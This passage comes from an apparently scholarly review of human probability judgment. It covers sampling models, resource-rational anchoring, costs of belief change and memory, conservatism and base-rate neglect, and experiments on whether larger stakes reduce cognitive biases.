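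Whether the extra three points are worth having depends on how long she takes to act after deciding. Suppose she faces one decision after another, earns a point for each correct choice and loses nothing for a wrong one. The unit of time in the table is the time it takes to draw one sample.

| Samples per decision | Correct choices | Points per 1,000 units if acting takes 10 units | Points per 1,000 units if acting takes 100 units |
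|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 7 | 65% | 38.2 | 6.07 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 0 | 0 |

If acting takes as long as drawing ten samples, a person earns more by drawing one sample than three. If it takes as long as drawing a hundred, three samples are better than one, and seven are best.

A person who has not yet thought about a question doesn't know what *p* is, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all its possible values, treating them as equally likely. Guessing is then right 50% of the time, one sample 67%, three samples 70% and unlimited samples 75%. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling, even if a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one earns. But when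 errors carry no penalty and acting is very quick, guessing is better. Someone who needs one second to act and another to draw a sample could make 100 random choices in 100 seconds and get about 50 right. With one sample per choice, she could make only 50 choices, and some would be wrong.

These results don't depend much on how people decide when to stop sampling. A person could stop once one option leads by a certain margin, or once a certain number of samples favor it, instead of fixing the number of samples beforehand. With these rules, people would earn slightly more when sampling takes little time or effort, but the average number of samples hardly changes.

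The theory also fits an old finding that the time people take to choose rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Vul and colleagues found that the best number of samples rises in the same way, while accuracy falls. People's accuracy also falls with more options when experimenters let them set their own pace.

However, the calculation assumes that another decision is always waiting. A participant with twenty urn problems to answer cannot earn more by rushing through them, unless she values the time she saves.

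It also concerns choices, whereas Edwards asked for probabilities, which require more samples. We can estimate how many with the Bayesian sampler. If all probabilities are equally likely and β is 1, the expected squared error after *N* samples is 1/(6(*N* + 2)). A fifth sample reduces this by 0.004 and a sixth by 0.003, so five samples are best for someone who thinks a sample is worth the effort only if it reduces the error by some amount between these two. As calculated earlier, five samples produce an average answer of 83% to Edwards's problem instead of 97%. If each sample took a hundredth of the effort, the best number would be about 68, and the average answer would still be only 95%. A conservative answer can therefore be the most efficient one over a range of problems, even when thinking takes very little effort.

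### Anchoring as stopping early

Vul and colleagues assume that people sample directly from their beliefs, but for complicated questions even one such sample may take too much computation. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman replaced these perfect samples with a gradual search and used it to explain anchoring.

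In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and their estimates were higher when the wheel had shown a high number. Tversky and Kahneman explained this as *anchoring and adjustment*, in which people start from the number they have just considered and move away from it, but not far enough.

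The model makes the adjustment a chain of small random steps that favours more plausible numbers, in the same way as the search for a diagnosis in Dasgupta and colleagues' model. After many steps, a person's estimate no longer depends on where she started. Before that, its average is roughly

*r*^*t* × anchor + (1 − *r*^*t*) × unbiased estimate

where *t* is the number of steps and *r* is the share of the bias that remains after each one. The bias shrinks by the same proportion every time, so later steps remove less of it than earlier ones, although they take just as long.

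For example, Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the figure for sea level, and adjust downwards. Suppose a person's knowledge would eventually lead her to 160°F, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias. If she minds the effort of a step as much as two degrees of error, she should take eight steps, because the eighth removes 2.2 degrees of bias and a ninth would remove only 1.7.

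| Cost of a step, in degrees of error | Best number of steps | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 162°F |
| 2 | 8 | 169°F |
| 4 | 5 | 177°F |

The answer is too high in every row, although the person has stopped at the best moment. This simplified calculation ignores the random variation in her estimates, which the full model includes. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman had studied the same trade-off between time and accuracy in an earlier paper, *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*. Statisticians call the early part of such a chain "burn-in" and usually throw it away because it still depends on the starting point.

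The model assumes that people settle on a number of steps in advance, according to what works best on average. This assumption helps explain why more distant anchors cause larger errors in experiments. With eight steps, an anchor twice as far from the truth leaves twice as much bias. If people could choose the ideal number of steps for each question separately, they would take more steps from a distant anchor and end up with about the same bias.

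The model reproduces ten published findings. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Lieder's summary of his doctoral thesis, lists most of them. Time pressure, alcohol, a second mental task and uncertainty about the answer all strengthen anchoring, while knowledge of the subject weakens it. The model also reproduces the effect of how extreme the anchor is.

The remaining findings concern paying people for accuracy, and they had seemed to require two separate explanations. Payment reduced anchoring when people had come up with the anchor themselves, but usually not when the experimenter had supplied it. Some psychologists concluded that people adjust only from their own anchors. Simmons and colleagues later found that payment increases adjustment from both kinds of anchor as long as people know which way to adjust. In the model, someone who has little idea of the answer finds steps in either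 direction about equally plausible, so the extra steps she takes for money mostly cancel out.

Explaining all this with one process is an achievement, but Lieder and his co-authors knew of these findings when they built the model. Two later experiments tested it more strictly and confirmed its prediction that, for both kinds of anchor, anchoring increases when taking time is penalized heavily and decreases when errors are. But the results don't show that people take random steps of this sort because, as the researchers acknowledge in the paper, any process of gradual improvement with diminishing returns would lead to the same general predictions.

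Stopping early could also produce either of the classic errors in urn problems, depending on the starting point. A person who starts from the prior and adjusts too little for the chips will be conservative, while one who starts from the share of red chips and adjusts too little for the prior will neglect the base rate. Edwards's problem has several natural starting points, so the theory would need to predict which one people use.

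### The cost of changing one's mind

Another possibility is that what costs people something is the change of belief itself. A simple model of this leads directly to Grether's formula.

The model needs a measure of how far a belief has moved. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. When there are two hypotheses and a person's probability for one of them goes from *p* to *q*, it is

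D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is zero if the belief stays the same. As *q* rises, D changes at a rate equal to the log odds of *q* minus the log odds of *p*.

Let *p* be the prior and *b* the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes. The person wants her new belief *q* to be close to *b*, but she also pays a penalty of λ for each unit of divergence from her old belief. She therefore chooses the *q* that minimizes

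D(*q*, *b*) + λ × D(*q*, *p*)

At the minimum, the rate of change of this sum is zero:

[log odds of *q* − log odds of *b*] + λ × [log odds of *q* − log odds of *p*] = 0

By Bayes' rule, the log odds of *b* are the log odds of *p* plus the log likelihood ratio. Substituting this and rearranging gives

log odds of *q* = log odds of *p* + log likelihood ratio / (1 + λ)

So the evidence has a weight *c* of 1/(1 + λ), and the prior odds keep their full weight (*d* = 1). Answering 80% to Edwards's problem corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, and answering 70% corresponds to a λ of 3.

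The model therefore produces conservatism but not base-rate neglect, although real people tend to underweight the prior as well. The model would underweight both if it penalized moving away from 50% instead of moving away from the old belief, because both weights would then be 1/(1 + λ). Combining the two penalties could match any pair of weights with *c* ≤ *d* ≤ 1. That range includes most of Benjamin's averages, but the combined model is so flexible that the match isn't much evidence for it.

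A constant λ also implies the same *c* for every piece of evidence. In experiments, *c* falls as samples get larger and as chips become more diagnostic. It also rises above 1 for weak signals, and no penalty on change can explain values above 1.

In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) present a broader version of this model. They argue that revising a belief takes mental effort and energy and can also harm a person socially, as when a politician breaks with her party. In their model, a person maximizes the utility of a belief minus λ times its divergence from the prior. The utility depends partly on how well the belief explains the evidence, weighted by α, and partly on how pleasant or useful the belief is to hold.

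Without the second part, the evidence has a weight of α/λ in log odds and the prior again has a weight of 1. Bayes' rule is the case where α and λ are both 1. When α is 1, this λ therefore equals 1 plus the λ in the formula above, and values of this λ greater than 1 produce conservatism.

Wishful thinking is possible because some beliefs are more pleasant than others. In one simulation, two people start with the same prior and see the same evidence, but each wants a different hypothesis to be true. They end up far apart when beliefs are easy to change, because each can readily believe what she likes, but stay closer to their shared prior when beliefs are hard to change. In this model, reluctance to change one's mind protects against wishful thinking but also slows learning.

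Hyland and Albarracin suggest presenting evidence in small portions because large changes of belief are especially demanding. Their formula only partly supports this, because splitting the evidence makes the change less demanding but no larger. Suppose someone who gives evidence a weight of 0.5 sees the twelve chips in two halves, each with four red and two blue. She moves from 50% to 70% and then to 84%. The total divergence is about half of what it would be if she moved to 84% at once, but she ends up at 84% either way.

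The paper tests these ideas only in simulations. The model is also an odd fit for urn experiments, because people have no social reason to resist changing their minds about a bag of poker chips. The penalty doesn't save any calculation either, since a person has to know the likelihood ratio before she can give it less weight. She does the full Bayesian calculation and then updates less than it implies. This makes the model quite different from theories in which people take shortcuts because calculation takes effort.

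Suppose that every revision, large or small, carries a fixed penalty equal to a squared error of 0.01. A person should then leave her belief alone until it is more than ten percentage points from where it should be, and then move it the whole way. This resembles the ratings in Biswas and colleagues' study, where people mostly left their answers unchanged but moved by about the right amount when they did revise them. A fixed penalty would not explain why people react too strongly to a card that should move them by only a percentage point or two.

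### The cost of remembering

Memory is a limited resource too, and using less of it can make people overreact. In *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2024) model people who make the best decisions they can with an imperfect memory of what they knew before. Earlier economic models in this tradition limited people's attention to new information but not their memory of past thoughts. This model limits memory instead, using Shannon's *mutual information*, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another.

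A simplified calculation shows why this leads to overreaction. Suppose someone is estimating the average of a long series of noisy numbers. Each time a new number arrives, she combines it with her previous estimate, which she remembers with some error. The variance of that error is a quarter of the variance of the numbers themselves. If her memory were perfect, the best weight for the twentieth number would be only 5%, since it is one of twenty equally good observations. With her imperfect memory, the best weight for the latest number settles at about 39%, however many she has seen. It is sensible for her to rely heavily on the latest number because it is the only one she knows exactly, but she seems to overreact to news when judged by an observer with the complete record.

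In a model by Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, a person's estimates never settle down. Forecasts vary randomly from person to person, and the bias in average beliefs never stops fluctuating. The researchers use the model to explain the overreaction that Afrouzi and colleagues observed in a laboratory forecasting experiment.

Limited memory could also help to explain base-rate neglect in the sequential urn experiments, where the prior is mostly the person's own previous answer. Someone who remembers that answer imprecisely should give it less than full weight, and Benjamin's average *d* for these experiments is 0.88. But the average is even lower, at 0.60, in the one-shot experiments, where the experimenter has just stated the prior and people have little to remember.

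## Tests that separate the explanations

Almost every explanation predicts that people respond too little to strong evidence, so more results of that kind cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which the predictions differ, such as when the evidence is very weak.

### A card that should move a belief by one point

Suppose two decks are equally likely, and one card raises the correct probability of one of them from 50% to 51%. Someone who thinks half the cards are uninformative moves only half as far, to 50.5%. Someone who incurs a penalty for changing her mind divides the log odds by 1 + λ, which also leaves her short of 51%. The Bayesian sampler multiplies the distance from 50% by *N*/(*N* + 2β), which is less than 1, so its average answer falls short too. A person who dislikes extreme answers has no reason to avoid 51%, and if she did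 avoid it, she would choose a number closer to 50%.

The table uses one possible setting for each explanation. Changing trust, λ, *N* or β can weaken or strengthen the pull towards 50%, but cannot reverse it. The row for extreme answers assumes that people report log odds accurately up to 1 and count only half of any excess, which is roughly the pattern Du Charme found.

| Explanation | 51% card | 55% card | 90% card |
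|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts half the cards | 50.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Penalty for changing a belief (λ = 1) | 50.5% | 52.5% | 75% |
| Bayesian sampler (*N* = 5, β = 1) | 50.7% | 53.6% | 79% |
| Avoids extreme answers | 51% | 55% | 83% |
| People in the first card experiment | 51.9% | 56.5% | 83% |

The last row comes from the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, using their formula for shrinkage towards a typical strength. At 90%, a dislike of extreme answers would produce the same answer that people give, so only the weak cards show that this dislike is not enough to explain people's answers.

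Cognitive imprecision can produce overinference from weak cards if people can tell which deck a card favours, because it shrinks the card's perceived strength towards a typical strength that is above zero. Selective attention, the other mechanism in Ba and colleagues' model, can also produce this overinference, so weak cards do not separate the two explanations.

The other explanations can fit the results with extra assumptions. Noor and Yang's theorem, for instance, allows a person to suspect that a card is more informative than she was told. Suppose she gives 90% weight to the stated proportions and 10% to the decks being split 64 to 36. She then answers 52.3% to the 51% card and 87.4% to the 90% card, which is the right pattern, too high for the first and too low for the second. But she is then shrinking the stated proportions towards a typical value, which is hardly the same as suspecting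 that a card is more informative than stated.

An explanation based on a penalty for changing one's mind would also need an opposing reward for responding to new evidence. That reward would have to disappear when a card carries no information, because nearly everyone stayed at 50% after such cards.

With a different stopping rule, a mental sampler can infer slightly too much from weak cards and too little from strong ones. Suppose a person draws mental samples until one deck leads by two, then applies the usual correction with β at 0.27. Her average answers for the three cards in the table are 51.1%, 55.6% and 85%. But after a 51% card, the wrong deck would reach a two-sample lead first 48% of the time, and someone who always drew five samples would favour the wrong deck equally often. In the experiments, nearly everyone moved in the right direction, even after weak cards. People also answered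 exactly 50% after uninformative cards, which a person who counts five samples can never do. It therefore seems unlikely that people judged these cards by mental sampling, though they may use it when they think about the weather.

### Buying cards, and decks that are nearly half and half

An error in reporting should affect only the numbers people report. In another part of the first experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before making a judgment, at 50 cents for one, $1.50 for two and $3 for three. One card is worth its price only if it is at least 57% diagnostic, yet most people bought at least one when cards were 55% or even 52.5% diagnostic. At 73%, the best choice was three cards, but 81% of people bought fewer.

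Someone who judged the evidence correctly but disliked writing down extreme numbers would have no reason to make these mistakes. Curiosity could explain some of the unnecessary purchases, and people may avoid the ends of any scale, including a scale of zero to three cards. But neither readily explains why, at 73%, more people bought zero or one card than bought two or three. People who bought more cards also moved their beliefs about half a percentage point further on the other questions, although this difference could be due to chance.

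People might also misread the percentages rather than the strength of the evidence, seeing 50.5% as clearly more than half and 49.5% as clearly less. The researchers found no sign of this with the decks that were not mirror images, where one deck had 50.5% or 49.5% of a suit and the other had 18%, 35%, 65% or 82%.

Suppose the second deck has 82% diamonds and the card is a diamond. The correct probability that it came from the second deck is 61.9% if the first deck has 50.5% diamonds and 62.4% if the first deck has 49.5%. Someone who treated 50.5% as 52% and 49.5% as 48% would answer 61.2% and 63.1%, so the gap between the two answers would be four times as large.

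The researchers therefore compared how sensitive people were to the strength of the evidence in the two cases. The exponent in their formula, which is 1 for a Bayesian, was 0.54 with 50.5% and 0.60 with 49.5%, each with a standard error of 0.05. The difference could be due to chance, and distorted percentages would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. But the researchers note that misjudging the distance between prior and posterior would produce much the same results as misjudging the evidence.

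### Scatter in repeated answers

People asked three times in half an hour how likely rain is on a random day in England will often give three different answers. Most theories of judgment predict a single answer and treat the variation as random error of a fixed size. In sampling models, the process that produces the answer also produces the variation, because the person imagines a new set of days each time.

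This can separate two models that predict the same averages. In Costello and Watts's model, people misread a fraction *m* of their samples. In the Bayesian sampler, people read their samples correctly but then adjust the count, and *m* is β/(*N* + 2β). Let *A* be the average answer to a question.

Misreading happens before the count. It changes the chance that a sample counts as rainy, and that chance is also the average answer. So the usual formula for the variance of a proportion applies:

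variance = *A*(1 − *A*)/*N*

The correction happens after the count. It pulls every possible answer towards 50%, which also brings the answers closer together. If *p* is the underlying belief, the variance is (1 − 2*m*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Substituting *A* = (1 − 2*m*)*p* + *m* gives

variance = *A*(1 − *A*)/*N* − *m*(1 − *m*)/*N*

The extra term is negative. With five samples and *m* at one in seven, the models compare as follows.

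| Underlying belief | Average answer in both models | Standard deviation if samples are misread | Standard deviation if the count is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 16 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 21% | 18 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 22 points | 16 points |

The difference is clearest in the first row, where someone is certain that an event never happens. If she sometimes misreads a sample, her answers will vary, but if she reads every sample correctly, the count is always zero and the correction always turns that into 14%.

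In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues tested the two models by plotting the variance of a person's answers to each question against *A*(1 − *A*). Both models predict a straight line with a slope of 1/*N*. The intercept is zero if people misread samples and negative if they correct the count. Random error of a fixed size would instead give a nearly flat line with a positive intercept. Typing errors and misunderstandings also add variance, so they could hide a negative intercept but not create one.

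The researchers first tested the method on simulated people. It detected a negative starting point in all 100 data sets in which the simulated people corrected their counts, and in none of the 100 in which they did not. The researchers then applied the method to four experiments, two of them new, in which participants answered every question three times. The questions in three experiments were about English weather, and those in the fourth were about future events, such as an early British election or a second term for Joe Biden.

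| Experiment | People | Start of the line | Slope | Implied *N* | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weather) | 59 | −0.026 | 0.372 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| 2 (weather) | 84 | −0.007 | 0.150 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| 3 (weather) | 69 | −0.024 | 0.324 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 4 (future events) | 111 | −0.006 | 0.156 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

All four lines start below zero, and chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The values of β are also close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had estimated from English phrases about probability. Two such different sources could have disagreed, so their agreement is the best evidence so far for the correction.

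The evidence is weaker for individual people. Only 76 of the 323 had a starting point clearly different from zero. But three answers per question give a poor estimate of variance, and the method also often missed the correction in individual simulated people.

The fitted values also imply that the correction is small. In Edwards's problem, they predict average answers between 89% and 93%, whereas most people answer between 70% and 80%. The correction may well be real, but it would explain only a small part of the conservatism in that problem.

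Sundh and colleagues mention two further limits. Misreading moves a question along the line without moving the line, so the test can detect a correction but cannot show that people never misread. Some models with noise on a log-odds scale, which are closely related to cognitive imprecision, can also produce a negative starting point if the noise is large enough. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed rule with random error added than against every alternative to sampling.

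If the correction reflects the probabilities people expect, it should change when most of the events they judge are rare. In *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, Tee, Sundh and Chater extended the method to detect a correction that pulls towards a value other than 50%. They found almost no such pull in four earlier experiments, but the events in those experiments were as often likely as unlikely. They then ran two new experiments with unequal numbers of likely and unlikely events, and the correction was still close to symmetric.

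Tee and colleagues suggest that the mind may be limited to symmetric corrections, or that the correction reflects a lifetime of experience that one session cannot change. They also suggest that people may have no prior over probabilities and instead move every answer towards the middle by a fixed procedure. This third explanation would keep the formula but remove much of what makes the model Bayesian.

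### Answers to related questions

The laws of probability also say how a person's answers to different questions should fit together. For example, icy days are either frosty or not, so

P(icy and frosty) + P(icy and not frosty) − P(icy) = 0

Researchers call such equations *probabilistic identities*. If a person's answers do not add up to zero on average, those answers break the laws of probability, and researchers can tell this without knowing how often it is really icy.

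Both sampling models predict that this identity will fail, because splitting an event into two parts adds *m* to the average total (if people draw the same number of samples for every question). To separate the models, Zhu and colleagues used identities with conditional probabilities, such as

P(icy if frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy if not frosty) × P(not frosty) − P(icy) = 0

In Costello and Watts's model, a person estimates the chance of ice on a frosty day from a general sample of days. She counts the days she reads as both icy and frosty, then divides by the number she reads as frosty. Multiplying the result by her estimate for frost cancels the division, so the identity holds on average even though she misreads some days. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only frosty days and corrects the count as usual, so there is no division by the frost count to cancel.

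Suppose somebody believes that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both. With *m* = 1/7, the sampler's average answers are 71% for ice on a frosty day, 16% for ice on a frost-free day and 21% for frost. These answers imply that 28% of days are icy, but the average direct answer is 21%, so the identity is about plus six points. It is negative if both events are common.

In the first experiment, 59 students at the University of Warwick judged two pairs of weather types, rare ones ("icy" and "frosty") and common ones ("normal" and "typical"). The types in each pair tend to occur together. The students answered 20 questions about each pair, three times each. Zhu and colleagues examined four identities of this kind for each pair. All four were positive for icy and frosty, and three of the four were negative for normal and typical, as the sampler predicts. Costello and Watts's model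 predicts zero for all eight. The sampler also fit the average answers of 40 participants best, while misreading fit best for 18 and simple counting for one.

Icy and frosty are almost synonyms, which may have made some questions confusing. People may have taken "normal or typical" as two names for the same thing. Leaving out every question with "or" reduced the sampler's lead only slightly, to 63% of participants against 34%.

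The other experiment had 84 participants and used more loosely related pairs, cold with rainy and windy with cloudy. The identities were close to zero. The sampler predicts only tiny departures from zero for events that are barely related, so this result did not separate the models. The sampler still fit the average answers of 52 participants better, while the misreading model fit those of the other 32 better.

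The outcome was less clear when Zhu and colleagues compared the models using individual answers instead of averages. They measured how much they would have to rearrange each model's predicted answers to match people's answers. When they allowed no more than 17 mental samples, the sampler fitted more people in both experiments. With looser limits, the models did equally well in the first experiment, and the misreading model did better in the second once the limit reached 24.

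Sundh and colleagues later helped to settle this by applying the same method to simulated people. On average, it overestimated the number of samples by about 20, while their own method was off by less than one. Their estimates for the two experiments, about three and seven samples, are well inside the range where the sampler fits better.

But the identities mainly test how people handle conditional questions. Zhu and colleagues point out that a person could imagine only frosty days and still misread some of them. A misreading model with this assumption would predict the same average answers as Zhu and colleagues' model for every question in the experiments. How much people's answers vary is therefore better evidence about whether they correct their counts.

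### A quantum rival

Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, notes that both models assume people's underlying degrees of belief are consistent with probability theory and place the errors in the judgments people state. Another group of models drops that assumption.

Quantum models of judgment use the mathematics of quantum physics but don't assume that the brain is a quantum computer. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. Considering one question turns the arrow, which changes the probabilities of the answers to the next question.

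Suppose someone reads about a politically active woman. The reader's state of mind is 80 degrees from the "bank teller" direction and 20 degrees from the "feminist" direction, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. The reader gives "bank teller" a probability of cos² 80°, or 3%. For "feminist and bank teller", the reader considers "feminist" first, which gives cos² 20° × cos² 60°, or 22%. The reader commits the conjunction fallacy because thinking of the woman as a feminist makes it easier to think of her as a bank teller too.

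The strongest evidence for the quantum model is that the order of questions affects people's answers. The share of people who say Bill Clinton is honest depends on whether they have just been asked about Al Gore. The basic Bayesian sampler cannot explain this, because it draws a new set of samples for every question. However, Costello and Watts had earlier found that their own model fitted several identities better than the quantum model, including the one about icy days at the start of the previous section.

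Early quantum models also had no settled account of why answers vary, so they made no prediction about scatter. The *quantum sequential sampler* adds a random process that turns the state of mind into a stated probability. One study compared it with the Bayesian sampler and the misreading model on an unusually large set of judgments. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking broke the laws of probability less often. The quantum sequential sampler reproduced this trend best, though the comparison also revealed limitations in it. Neither of the other two models explains the trend on its own, but both could accommodate it by assuming that reflective people draw more samples or misread fewer.

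### Whether the noise is useful

Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Noise in Cognition*, argue that variable answers are an essential feature of thinking rather than a fault. They think unreliable senses and clumsy responses may account for only a small part of the variation, and that most of it arises while people work out the answer. Unlike ordinary random error, the variation includes more large deviations than a bell curve would predict, and each answer is related to others given long before.

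*Understanding the structure of cognitive noise* (Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two features. Response times, for example, usually change little from one trial to the next but occasionally change a lot. A mental search that mostly takes small steps and sometimes makes a long jump could produce both features. But slow changes in attention or tiredness could also make answers drift, so these features alone do not show that the variation comes from sampling, let alone that it is useful.

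The kind of noise also matters. Sampling makes answers vary, but it replaces a calculation that nobody could carry out. Misreading the samples has no such benefit. Unless the true probability is exactly 50%, misreading moves the average estimate further from the truth and increases the scatter. This counts against Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that natural selection might have tolerated misreading because pulling estimates towards 50% makes them more accurate. With five samples and every probability equally likely, misreading one sample in seven raises the expected squared error from 0.033 to 0.048. Correcting the count to compensate for the small sample lowers it to 0.024, even though the two models predict the same average estimates.

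Some evidence still favours plain misreading. People sometimes answer 0% or 100%, which a person who corrects her counts can never do. But they may reach these answers by logic instead of sampling, and Zhu and colleagues' conclusions did not change when they excluded everyone who gave such an answer. The supposed correction also does not adapt to lopsided events, which is easier to explain if people are misreading their counts instead of correcting them.

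People may both misread and correct. Earlier work with the misreading model usually put *m* at about 0.1, and Sundh and colleagues estimated corrections of 0.04 to 0.08. Misreading 2% to 6% of samples would make up the difference. Sundh and colleagues find even this puzzling when the samples are imagined, because although a person may well misremember whether it rained last Tuesday, it is less clear how she could misread a day she has just made up.

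## Whether higher stakes, more time and expertise reduce the biases

The tests described so far mostly varied the evidence or the questions, but researchers can also vary the reward for a good answer. If people stop thinking early because more thought isn't worth the effort, they should think for longer and make smaller errors when they earn more for accuracy or lose less by taking longer. For example, drawing 20 mental samples instead of five would raise a person's average answer to Edwards's problem from 83% to 92% (with β at 1). Money should make much less difference to someone who distrusts the urn, misreads the question or doesn't know a better method.

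### Predicting when a bus will leave

The resource-rational model of anchoring predicts that people will move further from their starting point when the penalty for errors is high, and less far when the penalty for taking time is high. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys tested this with an online game in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Participants saw a bus timetable, ten past departure times and the time a commuter reached the stop. They then clicked on a timeline to predict when he would get on a bus.

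Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. Every participant went through four conditions. They lost 10 points for each unit of error in one, lost 30 points for each second they took in another, faced both penalties in a third, and faced no penalty in the fourth. In the first experiment, participants chose their own starting point, which the researchers estimated from the answers. In the second, participants first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor.

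The table shows how far people moved from the estimated starting point towards the actual departure time.

| What cost points | Own starting point (24 people) | Anchor supplied (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors and time | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

In both experiments, people moved furthest when only errors were penalized and least when only time was, as the model predicts. Part of this is unsurprising, because when errors carry no penalty, a random click earns as much as a careful one, and almost any theory would predict less effort. The first and third rows are a better test because the penalty for errors was the same in both. Penalizing time reduced the movement by 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

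The percentages do not measure how biased people were, because even a perfect forecaster would score below 100%. Each bus's delay was partly random, so she would predict something close to the average delay and miss the unusually early and late buses.

The second experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people start from the anchor. In the researchers' scenario, the two buses were due 20 minutes apart, and so were the high and low anchors. If people had started at those anchors and moved less than 30% of the way to the answer, as the estimates imply, their predictions would have been about 14 minutes apart. The average predictions were two minutes apart. The researchers estimated that the two starting points were only three minutes apart, so people must have done most of their moving before the process that the model describes began, or have started somewhere else.

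Lieder and colleagues also note that, with only two levels of each penalty, they cannot tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast way of answering and a slow one. Researchers dispute whether adjustment happens at all. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues report in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that they found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. This is a bigger problem for Tversky and Kahneman's original account than for a search by random steps, which can move in either direction.

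### A month's income for a right answer

The stakes in the bus game were tiny, since 100 points were worth one cent in the first experiment. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered far more to 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford sums that mattered to the students.

Each student answered two questions about one bias with no bonus, then two questions about a different bias with a bonus for a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The median student's monthly income was 12,000 shillings.

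The questions covered four biases.

- For base-rate neglect, students solved the breast cancer screening problem and a similar one about a car accident, one with percentages and the other with counts of people or cases.
- The Wason selection task asks which of four cards one must turn over to check a rule, such as "cards with an even number on one side are green on the other". The right choice is the even card and the card that isn't green, but many people turn over the green one. An easier version asks whom to check in a bar to enforce a drinking age.
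- The cognitive reflection test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- For anchoring, students compared an unknown quantity with a number close to 20 or 80, which depended on the last digit of their phone number, and then estimated the quantity.

The higher bonus made students spend 39% more time on each question, so they evidently believed it was real and cared about it, but it did little to improve their answers.

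| Task | Time with the small bonus | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 157 seconds | 56 seconds | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 303 seconds | 142 seconds | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates, counts | 369 seconds | 191 seconds | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Selection task, abstract | 175 seconds | 52 seconds | 19% | −4.8 points |
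| Selection task, drinking age | 106 seconds | 29 seconds | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the improvement in cognitive reflection is statistically significant. In the anchoring task, raising the anchor from 20 to 80 raised the average estimate by about 29 points with the small bonus and 30 with the large one.

For the two abstract problems, the data rule out a gain from large stakes of more than three or four percentage points. They are consistent with gains of up to 18 points for the version with counts and 14 points for the version with the drinking age, so large stakes may help people a good deal when a problem is easy to picture.

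The researchers asked 45 economists and 23 Harvard students with some training in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by a quarter between no bonus and the small one, and by another quarter between the small bonus and the large one. The students who answered the questions in fact did about equally well with no bonus and with the small one. That comparison is less reliable, though, because the unpaid questions always came first.

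### Whether the students could have done better by trying harder

A person who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong can find the mistake by checking the sum. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120 instead of 110. The screening problem has no such simple check. Someone who answers 80%, because that is how often the test detects cancer, can spend another two minutes on the answer and see nothing wrong with it. They need a different method, which they may not find by trying harder.

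Enke and colleagues also found that, among students with the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. This correlation could understate the value of time, because people who are struggling also take longer. But the effect of the randomly assigned bonus also suggests that extra time helps little, since it led students to spend more than two extra minutes on the base-rate problem with percentages without improving their answers.

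Many students may also have seen no need for more effort because they wrongly believed they already had the answer. Their average confidence rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the base-rate problems and 6.2 for the selection task, and the ratings hardly changed with the size of the bonus.

The researchers regard the anchoring result as a direct rejection of Lieder's model, which seems too strong. The model predicts that payment will do little to reduce the effect of an experimenter's anchor if people don't know which way to adjust. One question in Nairobi was how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and many students probably had little idea whether an anchor of 20 was too low or one of 80 too high. In the bus game, by contrast, participants had seen ten past departures and had practised with feedback. The Nairobi estimate is also imprecise enough that the large bonus could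 have weakened the anchor's effect by about a quarter.

So the two studies are compatible, because effort improved answers where people had a way to turn effort into accuracy. However, the Nairobi results count against the simplest resource-rational explanation, that students know how to solve the screening problem but decide it isn't worth the trouble. A month's income would surely make a short calculation worth the trouble for most people.

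### Payment, feedback and practice

Some of the earliest urn experiments compared paid and unpaid participants. Phillips and Edwards found that people learned more and differed less from one another when their pay depended on their answers. Conservatism was weaker under a logarithmic payment rule than under a quadratic one, although under both rules people earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs.

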